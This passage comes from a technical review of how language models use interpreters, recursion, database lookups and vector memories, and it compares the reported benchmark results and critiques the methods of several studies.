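The transformers had the same tools and the same traces, so an interface alone doesn't produce length generalisation. They probably failed because attention covers the growing record of earlier tokens, which soon extends over distances that never occurred in training. Even the 512-token window is long enough to include such distances, since a 5-digit addition takes only about 200 tokens by a rough count of its commands. Delétang and colleagues found a related problem in their transformers. Internal activations looked similar for sequences of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different at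 150, where the signals that mark each token's position took on new values.

### Repairing larger codebases

Malach and colleagues also tried a more realistic task, though still an artificial one. They generated small Python codebases with one function per file. A variable defined in the main function was missing from a function further down, and the repair was to pass it through every function in between. They collected about 100,000 traces from each of three agents:

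- a scripted agent that printed all the files and then wrote all the changes at once
- a scripted agent that ran the code, repaired up to three files and ran it again until the error was gone
- a language model with 32 billion parameters, which the researchers told what the bug was and how to fix it

They then trained Mamba and Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters each to imitate these agents on codebases of up to 16 functions. Both models had been pretrained on the same large collection of text and code. When trained to imitate the language model, Pythia did better than Mamba on small codebases, succeeding more than 90% of the time. On codebases larger than those in training, Mamba kept more of its accuracy than Pythia, but only if it had imitated one of the two agents that worked step by step. It failed on large codebases after imitating the agent that printed every file first. This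 fits the calculator result, since printing every file at once also requires a fixed-memory model to hold too much.

### Prompts that stay outside the model

Outsiders rarely know the lengths of the texts on which companies train their large language models. A practical limit is the context window, the longest input that a model accepts. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, describe a way to go beyond it with an ordinary Python interpreter:

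1. Software stores the user's prompt as a variable in the interpreter. The model receives only a short description of it, such as its length and opening words.
2. The model writes code that searches the variable, cuts it into pieces or prints small parts of it.
3. The code can also call a language model on any piece, for example inside a loop over 1,000 documents. The results go into other variables.
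4. The model sees a shortened version of whatever the code prints and writes more code.
5. When the model sets a variable for the final answer, the software returns its contents to the user.

The language model calls in the third step are sub-calls. At a recursion depth of 1, they go to an ordinary model, and at greater depths the called model gets its own interpreter.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a context window of 272,000 tokens, and used the smaller GPT-5-mini for sub-calls. The OOLONG benchmark asks for statistics about a long list of questions. The model first has to classify the questions by topic, so nearly every line affects the answer. OOLONG-Pairs asks about pairs of entries. A list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs, far too many for a model to go through one by one in text, but a loop can cover them easily. Scores are percentages.

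| Method | Questions about code (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | Research questions (6 to 11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summaries of the input | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, prompt in the model's input | 18.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 3.1 |
| OpenCode, prompt in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
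| Recursive, no sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The two rows for OpenCode, an existing coding agent, differ only in where the prompt is. OpenCode scored 0 on the research questions when the prompt was in the model's input, because the documents didn't fit in the context window, and 94 when the prompt was in a file. Using a file extended the model's capabilities under a limit on input length, and it required no training. Zhang and colleagues' own method did about as well on those questions, and at depth 1 it cost an average of $0.99 per question. They estimate that having GPT-5-mini read all the documents would cost $1.50 to $2.75.

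The inputs of OOLONG-Pairs fit easily in the context window, yet GPT-5 alone scored close to zero. Here the gain came from writing programs that process the input, and it grew with the depth of recursion. But OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions. OOLONG and the questions about code have 50 each, so a score near 50% on either has a standard error of about seven points, and many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

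### Whether the sub-calls cause the gain

Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, argue that recursion is not the main source of the improvement. They repeated three of the tests with and without sub-calls. The table compares their scores with those of Zhang and colleagues at depth 1.

| Model and task | Zhang and colleagues: without / with sub-calls | Alizadeh and colleagues: without / with sub-calls |
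|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, code | 58.0 / 62.0 | 65.2 / 59.5 |
| GPT-5, research | 88.0 / 91.3 | 89.7 / 86.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 36.0 / 56.0 | 50.5 / 53.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, code | 66.0 / 56.0 | 53.8 / 59.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder, research | 46.0 / 44.7 | 36.3 / 37.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 43.5 / 48.0 | 39.1 / 45.7 |

The two studies disagree, for both models, about whether sub-calls help on code and research questions. They agree only on OOLONG, where sub-calls helped every time. This makes sense because a program can find a phrase in a codebase by itself, but it needs a language model to judge the topic of each line. Putting the prompt in the interpreter was therefore the important step for most of these tasks.

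Alizadeh and colleagues also tested questions about documents and past dialogues, which depend more on understanding a text than on searching it. Recursion helped less on these than on questions about code. But they didn't test OOLONG-Pairs, the task on which Zhang and colleagues found the clearest benefit from depth. Their conclusion may therefore not hold for tasks that require comparing very many pairs of entries.

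Their alternative to recursion makes eight attempts in parallel, keeps those that reach the most common answer, and selects one by its stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. Without sub-calls, this raised GPT-5's scores to 74.1 on code, 94.6 on research and 60.7 on OOLONG. Eight parallel attempts take about as long as one but use far more computation, so the comparison is fair only if time is what matters.

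When the input was shorter than 131,000 tokens, the recursive method often did worse than the model alone. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) found the same with Kimi K2, an open-weight model, on OOLONG inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens. Kimi K2's score fell from 86.6% alone to 60.0% at depth 1 and 55.0% at depth 2. With DeepSeek v3.2, another open-weight model, the score rose from 0% alone to 42.1% at depth 1. The 0% is misleading because DeepSeek found the answers but wrote long explanations where the test required a fixed format.

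Wang used only 20 problems per condition and ran each condition once, but the slowdown was large. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds to find a number hidden in a long text when it read the text directly, and 344.5 seconds at depth 2, where its accuracy also fell from 100% to 70%. In one case, the model was asked for "magic numbers" in the text and answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead. Routing a short input through an interpreter adds steps that can go wrong, and it helps little if the model can already read the input reliably.

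### Hiding the earlier steps

Recursion may have a different benefit during training. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, define a simpler recursive model without an interpreter. The model writes a call that contains a subproblem, and software opens a new context containing only that subproblem. The same model solves it there, and the software adds the answer, but not the working, to the original context.

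*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test whether hiding earlier steps changes what a transformer learns. The task was to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. Two six-layer transformers learned from the same worked solutions, but one could read the full trace at every step and the other only the current subproblem.

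On new problems of the lengths seen in training, the transformer with the full trace needed more examples but caught up. The results were very different on longer problems. Training traces had at most 595 tokens, and the lengths below are given as multiples of that limit.

| Length of trace | Current subproblem only | Full trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
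| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

As problems got longer, the accuracy of the transformer with the full trace soon fell close to that of guessing a digit at random. The other transformer's accuracy declined only at the greatest lengths, where some of the subproblems were also longer than any in training.

Yang and colleagues explain the difference through simplicity. Suppose that a learner always picks the shortest rule that fits its training examples. A standard bound then limits the rule's error on new examples of the same kind. With probability at least 1 − δ,

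error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

where L is the length of the rule in bits and n is the number of examples. For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 1%, the error is at most 0.7%. They prove that a transformer with the full trace can imitate the recursive one with a rule that is longer only by a constant factor, so hiding the earlier steps makes little difference to this bound.

But the bound doesn't cover longer problems, and the shortest rule may fail on them. Suppose a network has to recognise strings with a block of zeros followed by an equally long block of ones. If the training strings have up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists these two strings fits the training data and may be shorter than a rule that compares the blocks, but it rejects every longer string that qualifies.

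A full trace offers more such shortcuts, because it contains values and patterns unrelated to the current subproblem. To check whether transformers use them, Yang and colleagues planted some. In one experiment, a number returned deep in the trace always equalled the final answer during training but not in the test. The transformer with the full trace scored 100% on problems like those in training and 7.0% in the test, where it copied the planted number 92.7% of the time. The transformer without access to the number scored 87.3% in the test.

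Cai and colleagues had used the same idea in their recursive version of the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, which cleared the LSTM's state at every call. The transformers of Malach and colleagues may have failed with pointers partly because their traces exposed all the earlier commands and replies, though nobody in these studies tested that directly. The benefit here comes from limiting what the controller reads, and a continuous memory that returned only the relevant cells could in principle provide it too.

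### Following a procedure and finding one

Both Yang and colleagues and Malach and colleagues gave their networks complete traces of a correct algorithm. Their results show that a network can learn to carry out a procedure and keep doing so on much longer problems, but not that it could have found the procedure on its own.

The networks of Delétang and colleagues had to find a method themselves, because they saw only inputs and answers. When the researchers inspected a network that had learned to reverse strings with a stack, they found that it used the expected method, pushing symbols until the input ended and then popping them. On the even-number task, which needs no outside memory, the networks left the stack unused. This success depended on continuous memory and gradients. Networks can also discover methods using discrete commands. Those of Nachum and colleagues learned from rewards to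 add 2,000-digit numbers, but only a few of their training runs got that far.

Recursive language models fall in between. Nobody gives the model a program for the task, but it has already learned to code, and its instructions contain examples of how to divide a problem. Zhang and colleagues found that such examples improved results on OOLONG even when they came from an unrelated task.

A 2026 revision of their paper measures how much it matters to split a problem well. On LongCoT-mini, a set of problems with many dependent steps, they compared GPT-5.2 alone with a recursive version, with and without hints about how to split each problem.

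| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Recursive | Recursive with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Overall | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

In mathematics and computer science, the model did much worse with the interpreter than without it until it received the hints. The interface was the same with and without the hints, so the difficulty was in finding a suitable procedure.

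Training can teach some of this skill. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 1,000 successful traces from a larger model. The traces came from unrelated tasks, but they improved its results on the four main benchmarks by a median of 28%. In another experiment, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model without traces, using only rewards for correct answers. It learned to find and reproduce two passages in texts of 64,000 tokens, and the skill carried over to eight passages in texts of a million tokens. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a network discovering, through a discrete interface, a procedure that works on texts longer than those in training, although the model could already write Python before training.

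## Facts kept in a database rather than in the weights

A network that has learned a general procedure for looking up facts should be able to answer questions from a database it has never seen. Houliston and colleagues proved that a small transformer can do this without extra parameters for each new fact, then tested whether training produces one.

### When small networks start to look facts up

Houliston and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2,000 to 600,000 parameters to answer fixed-format questions about their synthetic biographies, which contain four random facts about each person. Some networks had to answer from their weights. The others learned to write a query, which software ran on an SQL database before the network wrote its answer. For each number of facts, the researchers looked for the smallest network that answered at least 95% of the questions correctly.

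Without the database, the results roughly followed a straight line:

parameters needed ≈ 8.14 × number of facts + 5,171

For 10,000 facts, this gives about 86,600 parameters. A fact in these biographies contains 7.8 bits on average, so each additional parameter stored slightly less than one bit. For small numbers of facts, the number of parameters needed grew more slowly than the line predicts.

With the database, the requirement also grew at first, but it levelled off at around 1,000 facts. To find out why, Houliston and colleagues connected the trained networks to databases of new facts. Networks trained on fewer than about 1,000 facts did worse on these than a model that gives the same answer to every question, because they had memorised their training data despite having a database. Networks trained on more facts had learned a general rule for writing queries that also worked on the new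 databases.

Training lasted up to 100,000 steps of 128 examples, so a network with 1,000 facts could train on each one about 12,800 times. With so few names and so much repetition, a network can do well in training without learning to copy an unfamiliar name into a query. The threshold of 1,000 probably depends on the size of the networks and the format of the questions. But the experiment shows that a network can have a working interface, get high scores in training and still not learn to use the interface for unfamiliar names.

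Another experiment confirmed that facts that follow a pattern take fewer parameters to memorise. Each fact depended on the person's family name with probability α and was random otherwise. As α rose, smaller networks could memorise the same number of facts.

### What memorising does to a pretrained model

Houliston and colleagues also fine-tuned six existing language models, with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, on 500 to 50,000 of the synthetic facts. They trained each model until it could recall at least 95% of the facts, either from its weights or through the database. Then they tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a passage.

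Models that learned to look up facts kept almost all of their original HellaSwag accuracy, while models that memorised the facts lost accuracy, especially if they were small or had many facts to learn. Larger models lost less, but their accuracy also fell beyond 10,000 facts. Memorisation also changed the probabilities that models gave to ordinary text much more than lookup did.

Limited capacity is unlikely to have caused the damage, though the researchers partly attribute it to that. At 7.8 bits each, 50,000 facts take up 390,000 bits. Earlier experiments found that models store two bits per parameter, so even the smallest model could hold these facts in about 0.15% of its parameters. The researchers' other explanation, that updates for new facts interfere with what the weights already encode, is more plausible. Models learned the format of a lookup in fewer than 20 training steps, while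 memorisation took far more, and the number grew with the number of facts. The memorising models therefore went through many more updates, each of which could disturb other skills.

The effect of model size is also hard to isolate because the two smallest models had a learning rate 50 times that of the largest, and a higher learning rate changes the weights more at each step. Lookup training was sometimes unstable, and the researchers had to stop it early to prevent a loss of other abilities. HellaSwag is only one test, so it could miss damage to other skills.

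### A language model that looks up facts from the start

Fine-tuning adds lookup to a model that has already memorised many facts. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026) instead trained models from scratch to look up facts. A separate language model with 8 billion parameters first marked the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, producing a table of 54.6 million facts, each with a subject, a relation and a value.

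For example, in the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", the annotator inserts a lookup just before the date. The lookup contains the subject "Napoleon", the relation "Birth Date" and the value "August 15, 1769". The date appears twice, once as the value from the table and once in the sentence.

Training uses the ordinary task of predicting the next token, but leaves the returned value out of the loss:

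L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 0 for the tokens of the returned value and the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for all other tokens. The model therefore isn't trained to predict the date inside the lookup. It is still trained to predict the date in the sentence, but it can copy that date from the lookup a few tokens earlier.

After training, the model produces the same sentence as follows:

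1. It writes "Napoleon was born on" and then a marker that opens a lookup.
2. It writes "Napoleon", a separator, "Birth Date" and a marker that requests the value.
3. Software converts the query into a vector and finds the most similar entry in the table. A query for "Birthday" can therefore still find "Birth Date".
4. The software inserts "August 15, 1769" and closes the lookup. If no entry is similar enough, it inserts "unknown" instead.
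5. The model copies the date into the sentence and continues writing.

The query is a discrete command, but training doesn't need REINFORCE because the annotator has already written a suitable query at each point. These queries play much the same role as the traces used to train the Neural Programmer-Interpreter.

### Accuracy with and without lookups

Zhao and colleagues trained models of four sizes on this text, along with standard models of the same sizes on the same text without lookups. The table gives the standard model's score first and the lookup model's second. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 8 is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. FactScore is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. T-REx tests whether a model can fill in the missing word in a factual statement,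 and PopQA tests knowledge of obscure subjects. The last column averages five tests of general language understanding and comes from an earlier version of the paper, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025).

| Model | Perplexity | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA | General language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 124 million | 14.1 / 11.8 | 10.7 / 20.6 | 41.2 / 54.6 | 18.5 / 49.9 | 36.3 / 37.0 |
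| Llama 2 design, 176 million | 8.5 / 6.7 | 10.1 / 30.6 | 46.3 / 54.1 | 24.6 / 49.6 | 36.7 / 37.2 |
| GPT-2 design, 355 million | 12.2 / 9.9 | 14.4 / 23.9 | 44.9 / 58.7 | 21.4 / 52.0 | 37.7 / 37.7 |
| Llama 2 design, 382 million | 7.7 / 6.3 | 14.0 / 31.9 | 52.0 / 58.1 | 22.7 / 50.8 | 37.7 / 37.8 |

Database lookups improved perplexity and factual accuracy at every model size. Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters had about 18 times as many parameters as the largest lookup model, but no database. The lookup model scored nearly as high on FactScore (31.9 against 34.0) and T-REx (58.1 against 60.5), and much higher on PopQA (50.8 against 29.2).

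The table of facts would probably not have fitted in the small models. At two bits per parameter, the largest of them could store about 764 million bits, or 14 bits per fact if it stored nothing about language. Specifying one of the table's 16.2 million distinct values takes up to 24 bits, although many facts are predictable enough to need fewer.

The standard models also had little chance to memorise facts. They were trained on each passage eight times, and Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that a model may need to see a fact hundreds of times to learn it well. Longer training might therefore have narrowed the gap, but it would have taken much more compute.

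The tests also forced or encouraged lookups. On T-REx, the software forced a lookup at the missing word. For the biographies, it raised the probability of the markers that start and structure a lookup. When measuring perplexity, it forced lookups at the places the annotator had chosen. So these scores measure how well a model writes queries and uses the replies, but they are weaker evidence of whether it knows when to look something up. The T-REx scoring also counted an answer as correct if it appeared among the first five words. When only the first token counted, the largest model's gain shrank from 6.1 points to 0.1.

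The general language scores show no loss from moving facts out of the weights, but the models had little ability to lose. All eight scored between 36 and 38 on these tests, where random guessing would score 30.7. The result is consistent with offloading facts being harmless at this size, but it is little evidence about larger models.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the table with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. They gave OpenAI's original GPT-2 with 355 million parameters four Wikipedia passages per question. It scored 75.8 on T-REx, well above the 58.7 of the lookup model of the same size, but lower on FactScore (20.1 against 23.9) and PopQA (37.5 against 52.0). T-REx takes its statements from Wikipedia, so a search can often find the exact sentence. The lookup model had the advantage of being trained to use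 its interface throughout, which GPT-2 was not.

### Deleting a fact

When facts are in a table, an operator can correct or delete them without retraining the model. Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. They taught a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters to look up these facts, then deleted the entries for 5% of the authors. In a statistical test, its answers did not differ significantly from those of a model trained without those authors, and its scores on other questions did not fall. Negative preference optimisation, which trains a model away from the unwanted answers, reduced the model's general performance.

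This was an easy setting for deletion. The authors were fictional, so the model could not have read about them before, and GPT-4o had annotated the entire dataset to put its facts in the table. If an annotator misses a fact in ordinary text, the fact stays in the training loss and the model may memorise it.

Zhao and colleagues switched off the database for the models trained on Wikipedia, which gives some indication of how much remains in the weights. The largest model's FactScore fell from 31.9 to 12.8, slightly below the standard model's 14.0. Its T-REx score fell from 58.1 to 38.5, compared with 52.0 for the standard model. The model clearly depended on the database, but it could still complete more than a third of the T-REx statements without it. Some of those answers may be guesses from context, since a name can suggest a nationality, and others may be memorised facts.

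Facts that remain in the weights can also contradict the database. *MemToC* (2026) tests language models on such conflicts, using 542 factual questions and tools whose results may be right or wrong. Fine-tuning could make models better at choosing the correct source, but often made them worse at declining to answer when they should. Training a model without the facts avoids some of these conflicts, but leaves it with less knowledge for detecting wrong entries.

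### The costs of a table

Annotation takes a lot of computation. Running a network takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes roughly six. By this estimate, one pass of the annotator over 3 billion tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, nearly as many as the 6 × 10¹⁹ needed to train the largest lookup model. The same annotated text can train many models, though, and annotating it takes no more computation when those models are larger. Each lookup also adds tokens, which increases the computation needed for both training and use.

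GPT-4o wrote the annotator's training examples, and it could read a whole passage before placing a lookup. Some of its queries therefore relied on information from later in the text, which a model writing from left to right wouldn't have. Zhao and colleagues trained another model to detect such queries and discarded the worst 10%.

Many facts, such as why Napoleon lost at Waterloo, don't fit the format of subject, relation and value as a birth date does. Even among simple facts, the same relation can have many names. The table contains 8.5 million distinct relations for 9.5 million subjects, whereas Houliston and colleagues used only four attributes. Zhao and colleagues varied the share of marked facts moved to the database from none to all, starting with those that were hardest for a standard model to learn. Within the range that the table covers, both perplexity and factual accuracy improved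 as the share rose.

With so many relations, a search for the most similar entry can return the wrong one. In a sample biography of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura, the model queried the table for the year he joined a club, and the table returned the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale. The model then wrote 2013, which the lookup had not supplied. When it queried the table about his first match as a starter, it got "Uruguay" and wrote "September". The reply "unknown" causes a similar problem, because the models were never trained to continue after it.

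Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent bad queries by restricting the model to subjects and relations in the table. This lowered the largest model's FactScore from 31.9 to 23.5, so letting the model write approximate queries helped more than the resulting errors hurt. A later design replaces the written query with a vector.

### Reasoning over facts outside the weights

A model can reason about a fact once a lookup has put it in the text. To decide whether Napoleon was older than his brother Joseph, it could look up both birth dates and compare them. But it first has to identify which facts it needs, and it may fail to do so if its weights store little about the subject. The table is also organised by subject and relation, so the model can't directly look up who was born on August 15, 1769.

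Zhao and colleagues did not test reasoning that combines several facts. In the 2025 version of their paper, they place such questions outside the model's current scope and call complex reasoning an open challenge. Storing facts in the weights doesn't solve the problem either. Houliston and colleagues cite experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li in which language models, including GPT-4, were good at recalling stored facts but poor at comparing them or searching them in reverse. Neither group directly compared the two kinds of storage on such questions, so their results don't show whether keeping facts in a table makes reasoning harder.

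### How large a model has to be

An influential early result suggested that small language models gain little from tools. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a language model propose tool calls at various points in its own training text. Software ran the calls, and the researchers kept only those whose results made the following words easier to predict. For example, in the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", a calculator call that divides 400 by 1,400 helps the model predict "29%". The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the text with the useful calls included.

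When Schick and colleagues repeated this with smaller models, most tools helped only at about 775 million parameters or more. But Zhao and colleagues' lookup models all benefited greatly at less than half that size. These models also had far more practice with a single kind of query. Zhao and colleagues had a table of 54.6 million facts, whereas Schick and colleagues' method produced only 51,987 examples with question-answering calls and 3,680 with calculator calls, even with the loosest filter they list. The 775 million figure is therefore better understood as a result of one training method in 2023 than as a minimum size for using tools.

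Small models can still have trouble learning to use a new tool. In *Improving Tool Internalization for Small Models*, a Stanford student project, Bohacek and Zhang report that a few examples in the prompt are often not enough and that fine-tuning can cause a model to forget other skills. Houliston and colleagues found that the Llama models learned lookup more readily than the SmolLM models, a difference they attribute to pretraining. The theorem about small models in *T1* doesn't address this, because it assumes the model already uses its tool correctly.

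## Text and vectors compared as memory for language models

The lookup models of Zhao and colleagues must write a subject and a relation for every query, and a badly worded relation can return the wrong fact. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the model search with a vector instead, while the database still returns readable text. Feldman and colleagues also retrained the textual-query model with the same architectures on the same Wikipedia corpus, so their comparison of the two kinds of query is the closest one. Other researchers have built memories that return vectors instead of text.

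A memory that uses vectors can still be discrete. Feldman and colleagues' search picks a single entry, and no gradient passes through the choice, unlike with the soft reads in the 2016 comparison by Gulcehre and colleagues.

### A vector query with a readable reply

When the model writes about Napoleon, a lookup might run as follows:

1. The model writes "Napoleon was born on" and then a marker that announces a fact.
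2. Software takes the model's hidden state at the marker, the vector that the last layer of the network computes there, and uses it as the query.
3. The software compares this vector with the keys in the database, which are also vectors, and picks the most similar. Each key has a short piece of text attached.
4. The software inserts that text, "August 15, 1769", and a closing marker, and the model continues. If no key is similar enough, the model continues without a fact.

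As in the earlier design, the next-token loss leaves out the text of each fact. A second loss teaches the model to produce useful query vectors. For each fact, an annotator model writes a question that the fact answers, such as "When was Napoleon born?" The network reads the question too and produces a vector at its end. Training pulls this vector towards the one at the fact marker and pushes apart the vectors of different facts. With B facts in a batch, marker vectors f and question vectors q, one half of this contrastive loss is

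L = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [ exp(fᵢ · qᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(fᵢ · qₖ/τ) ]

The other half swaps f and q. The contrastive loss is the average of the two, and it has a quarter of the weight of the next-token loss. All the vectors have length 1, and τ is 0.07. Suppose a marker vector has a similarity of 0.8 with its own question and 0.5 with each of 100 others. The fraction inside the logarithm is then 42%, and the loss for that fact is 0.87. Raising the similarity with its own question to 0.9 increases the fraction to 75% and reduces the loss to 0.29.

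The fraction is a softmax that compares the facts in one batch during training, whereas the finished model makes a hard choice among millions of entries. As with the textual queries, the annotations make REINFORCE unnecessary.

### Vector queries against textual queries

On 1,000 articles from Simple English Wikipedia, vector lookups reduced perplexity from 14.4 to 11.8 for models with 135 million parameters and from 14.0 to 10.5 for models with 360 million. The baselines were standard models with no database, so these results don't show whether vector queries work better than textual ones. The comparisons also use the annotator's placement of the fact markers. The models ranked in the same order on a more pessimistic measure, which penalises a model for failing to predict a marker.

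The tests of factual accuracy do include the textual-query model. TriviaQA and SimpleQA consist of short factual questions. The other three tests are the ones Zhao and colleagues used. Scores are percentages.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million, no database | 6.4 | 15.2 | 0.1 | 38.2 | 10.4 |
| 135 million, textual query | 13.4 | 27.2 | 6.2 | 42.9 | 23.1 |
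| 135 million, vector query | 28.4 | 47.3 | 18.2 | 40.5 | 35.0 |
| 360 million, no database | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
| 360 million, textual query | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
| 360 million, vector query | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 |

Vector queries did much better on four of the five tests. On the fifth, T-REx, textual queries did better at 135 million parameters and tied at 360 million. The models with textual queries also scored slightly higher on general language tests, by 1.2 points at the smaller size and 1.5 at the larger.

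The two models also differ in ways other than the form of the query. The vector model's database has about 240 million entries and the textual model's has about 145 million, although both come from the same corpus. The vector database can also hold facts that don't fit the textual database's format. Different annotators prepared the two sets of training text, and the textual queries went through a separate encoder that was not trained with the model.

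Results from the original textual-query models are another reason for caution. Zhao and colleagues reported PopQA scores of about 50 at similar sizes, nearly twice the 26.6 of the rebuilt version, although Feldman and colleagues describe the rebuilt version as stronger. The scores aren't directly comparable because the architectures and training text differ, and several of the original tests forced or encouraged lookups. But they suggest that part of the textual model's deficit could come from failing to start a lookup. When Feldman and colleagues forced their smaller vector model to look something up before answering, its T-REx score rose from 40.5 to 49.8, but they ran this test only on vector models.

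A third model is a better control. It learned from the same annotated corpus as a vector model with 360 million parameters, this time including 90 billion tokens of web text, but it wrote out a question of about 13 tokens before each lookup. It scored lower on every test, for example 43.2 against 50.6 on PopQA and 15.4 against 36.9 on TriviaQA. It also took 28.6 milliseconds to form a query, compared with 2.2 for the vector model. However, the written questions went through a separate encoder, while the vector model learned to turn questions into vectors during its own training. Its advantage may therefore come more from the jointly trained search than from the lack of words in the query.
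Using the vector model to encode the written questions would have helped test this.

### Experiences stored as eight vectors

An agent that operates a computer can learn from records of earlier tasks, but a record of screenshots and actions often exceeds 15,000 tokens. In *Design Space for Scaling Continuous Memory in Multimodal Computer-Use Agents*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compress each record into eight vectors. A vision-language model encodes the record, and a small trained network condenses the result. For each new task, software finds the ten most relevant records and places their 80 vectors before the agent's input.

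The text baseline, Reasoning Bank, turns records from the same pool into written guidance. The table shows average success rates on web tasks for agents built on five open-weight Qwen models.

| Model | No memory | Text memory | Vector memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion parameters | 20.4% | 22.8% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 22.9% | 24.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 12.5% | 17.5% | 31.9% |
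| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 21.9% | 22.7% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 22.5% | 28.4% | 33.9% |

Some of this advantage could come from vectors taking up less of the agent's input. A text memory takes hundreds of tokens. At 400 tokens each, 50 text memories would fill 20,000 positions, while 50 vector memories fill 400 positions. When Wu and colleagues raised the number of retrieved memories from 3 to 50, success generally rose faster with vectors than with text.

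With only three memories, the text fits easily, yet the vectors still did better. Wu and colleagues conclude that the vectors are also a better representation. But the vectors encode screenshots, while the text memory contains only words and may omit details such as the position of a button. The two memories therefore differ in content as well as form. The researchers also trained the vector encoder on about 1,400 records for the web tasks, whereas Reasoning Bank relies on prompts. A fairer text baseline would include descriptions of each screen's layout, written by a model trained to write them.

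Another experiment raises doubts about how much the individual memories matter. The researchers replaced two of the ten retrieved records with poorly matching ones. On Amazon shopping tasks, the success rate of the 7-billion-parameter agent fell only from 53.6% to 48.8%, still well above the 14.6% without memory. They attribute this to general patterns of interaction that even unrelated records contain. Alternatively, the trained encoder may produce vectors that help the agent regardless of which record it encodes. Replacing all ten records would show how much of the gain depends on retrieving the right ones.

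Text memory sometimes worked better than vectors on short tasks that follow fixed rules. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the 8-billion-parameter agent completed 27.3% of the tasks in the code editor VS Code when it used text memory and 18.2% when it used vectors. Overall, it completed 20.9% with vectors, 19.0% with text and 18.1% with neither.

### Vectors added to the full text

*MEMORILLA* (Fallahpour, Idehpour et al., 2026) tests a vector memory on text games where an agent has 50 turns to explore rooms, find objects and complete a goal. An encoder turns each past turn into a vector. A trained memory module then reads all these vectors through soft attention, guided by the current situation, and produces eight new vectors for the agent's input. The language model stays frozen, while the module learns from game scores through GRPO, a relative of REINFORCE that compares each attempt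 with others at the same game.

The agent with Memorilla completed 37.5% of 40 held-out games in at least one of three attempts, compared with 25.0% for the same agent with only the text history. Averaged over all attempts, the success rate was 24.2% with Memorilla and 18.6% with text alone. With an untrained memory module, the agent did slightly worse than with text alone, so the extra vectors help only after training.

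The text history remained in the input in every condition, so the experiment compares text plus vectors with text alone. It doesn't show that vectors can replace the text. The memory module was also trained with rewards on these games, while the text-only agent was not. Training an agent with the same rewards to write notes to itself would separate the benefit of vectors from the benefit of training.

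The sample is also small. The difference between 37.5% and 25.0% is five games out of 40, and only 30 of those 40 games were distinct. If each game counts as independent, the difference has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

In other tests, Fallahpour and colleagues did replace the text. Memorilla condensed collections of documents into 16 vectors, and a frozen language model with 8 billion parameters answered questions from them. On FactKG, a test of claims about a database of facts, the model scored 84.3% with the vectors and 80.4% when it read all the documents as text. On PubMedQA, where the documents total only 324 tokens on average, it scored 59% with the vectors and 67% with the full text. The memory module had trained on examples from these benchmarks, but the models that read the text had not.

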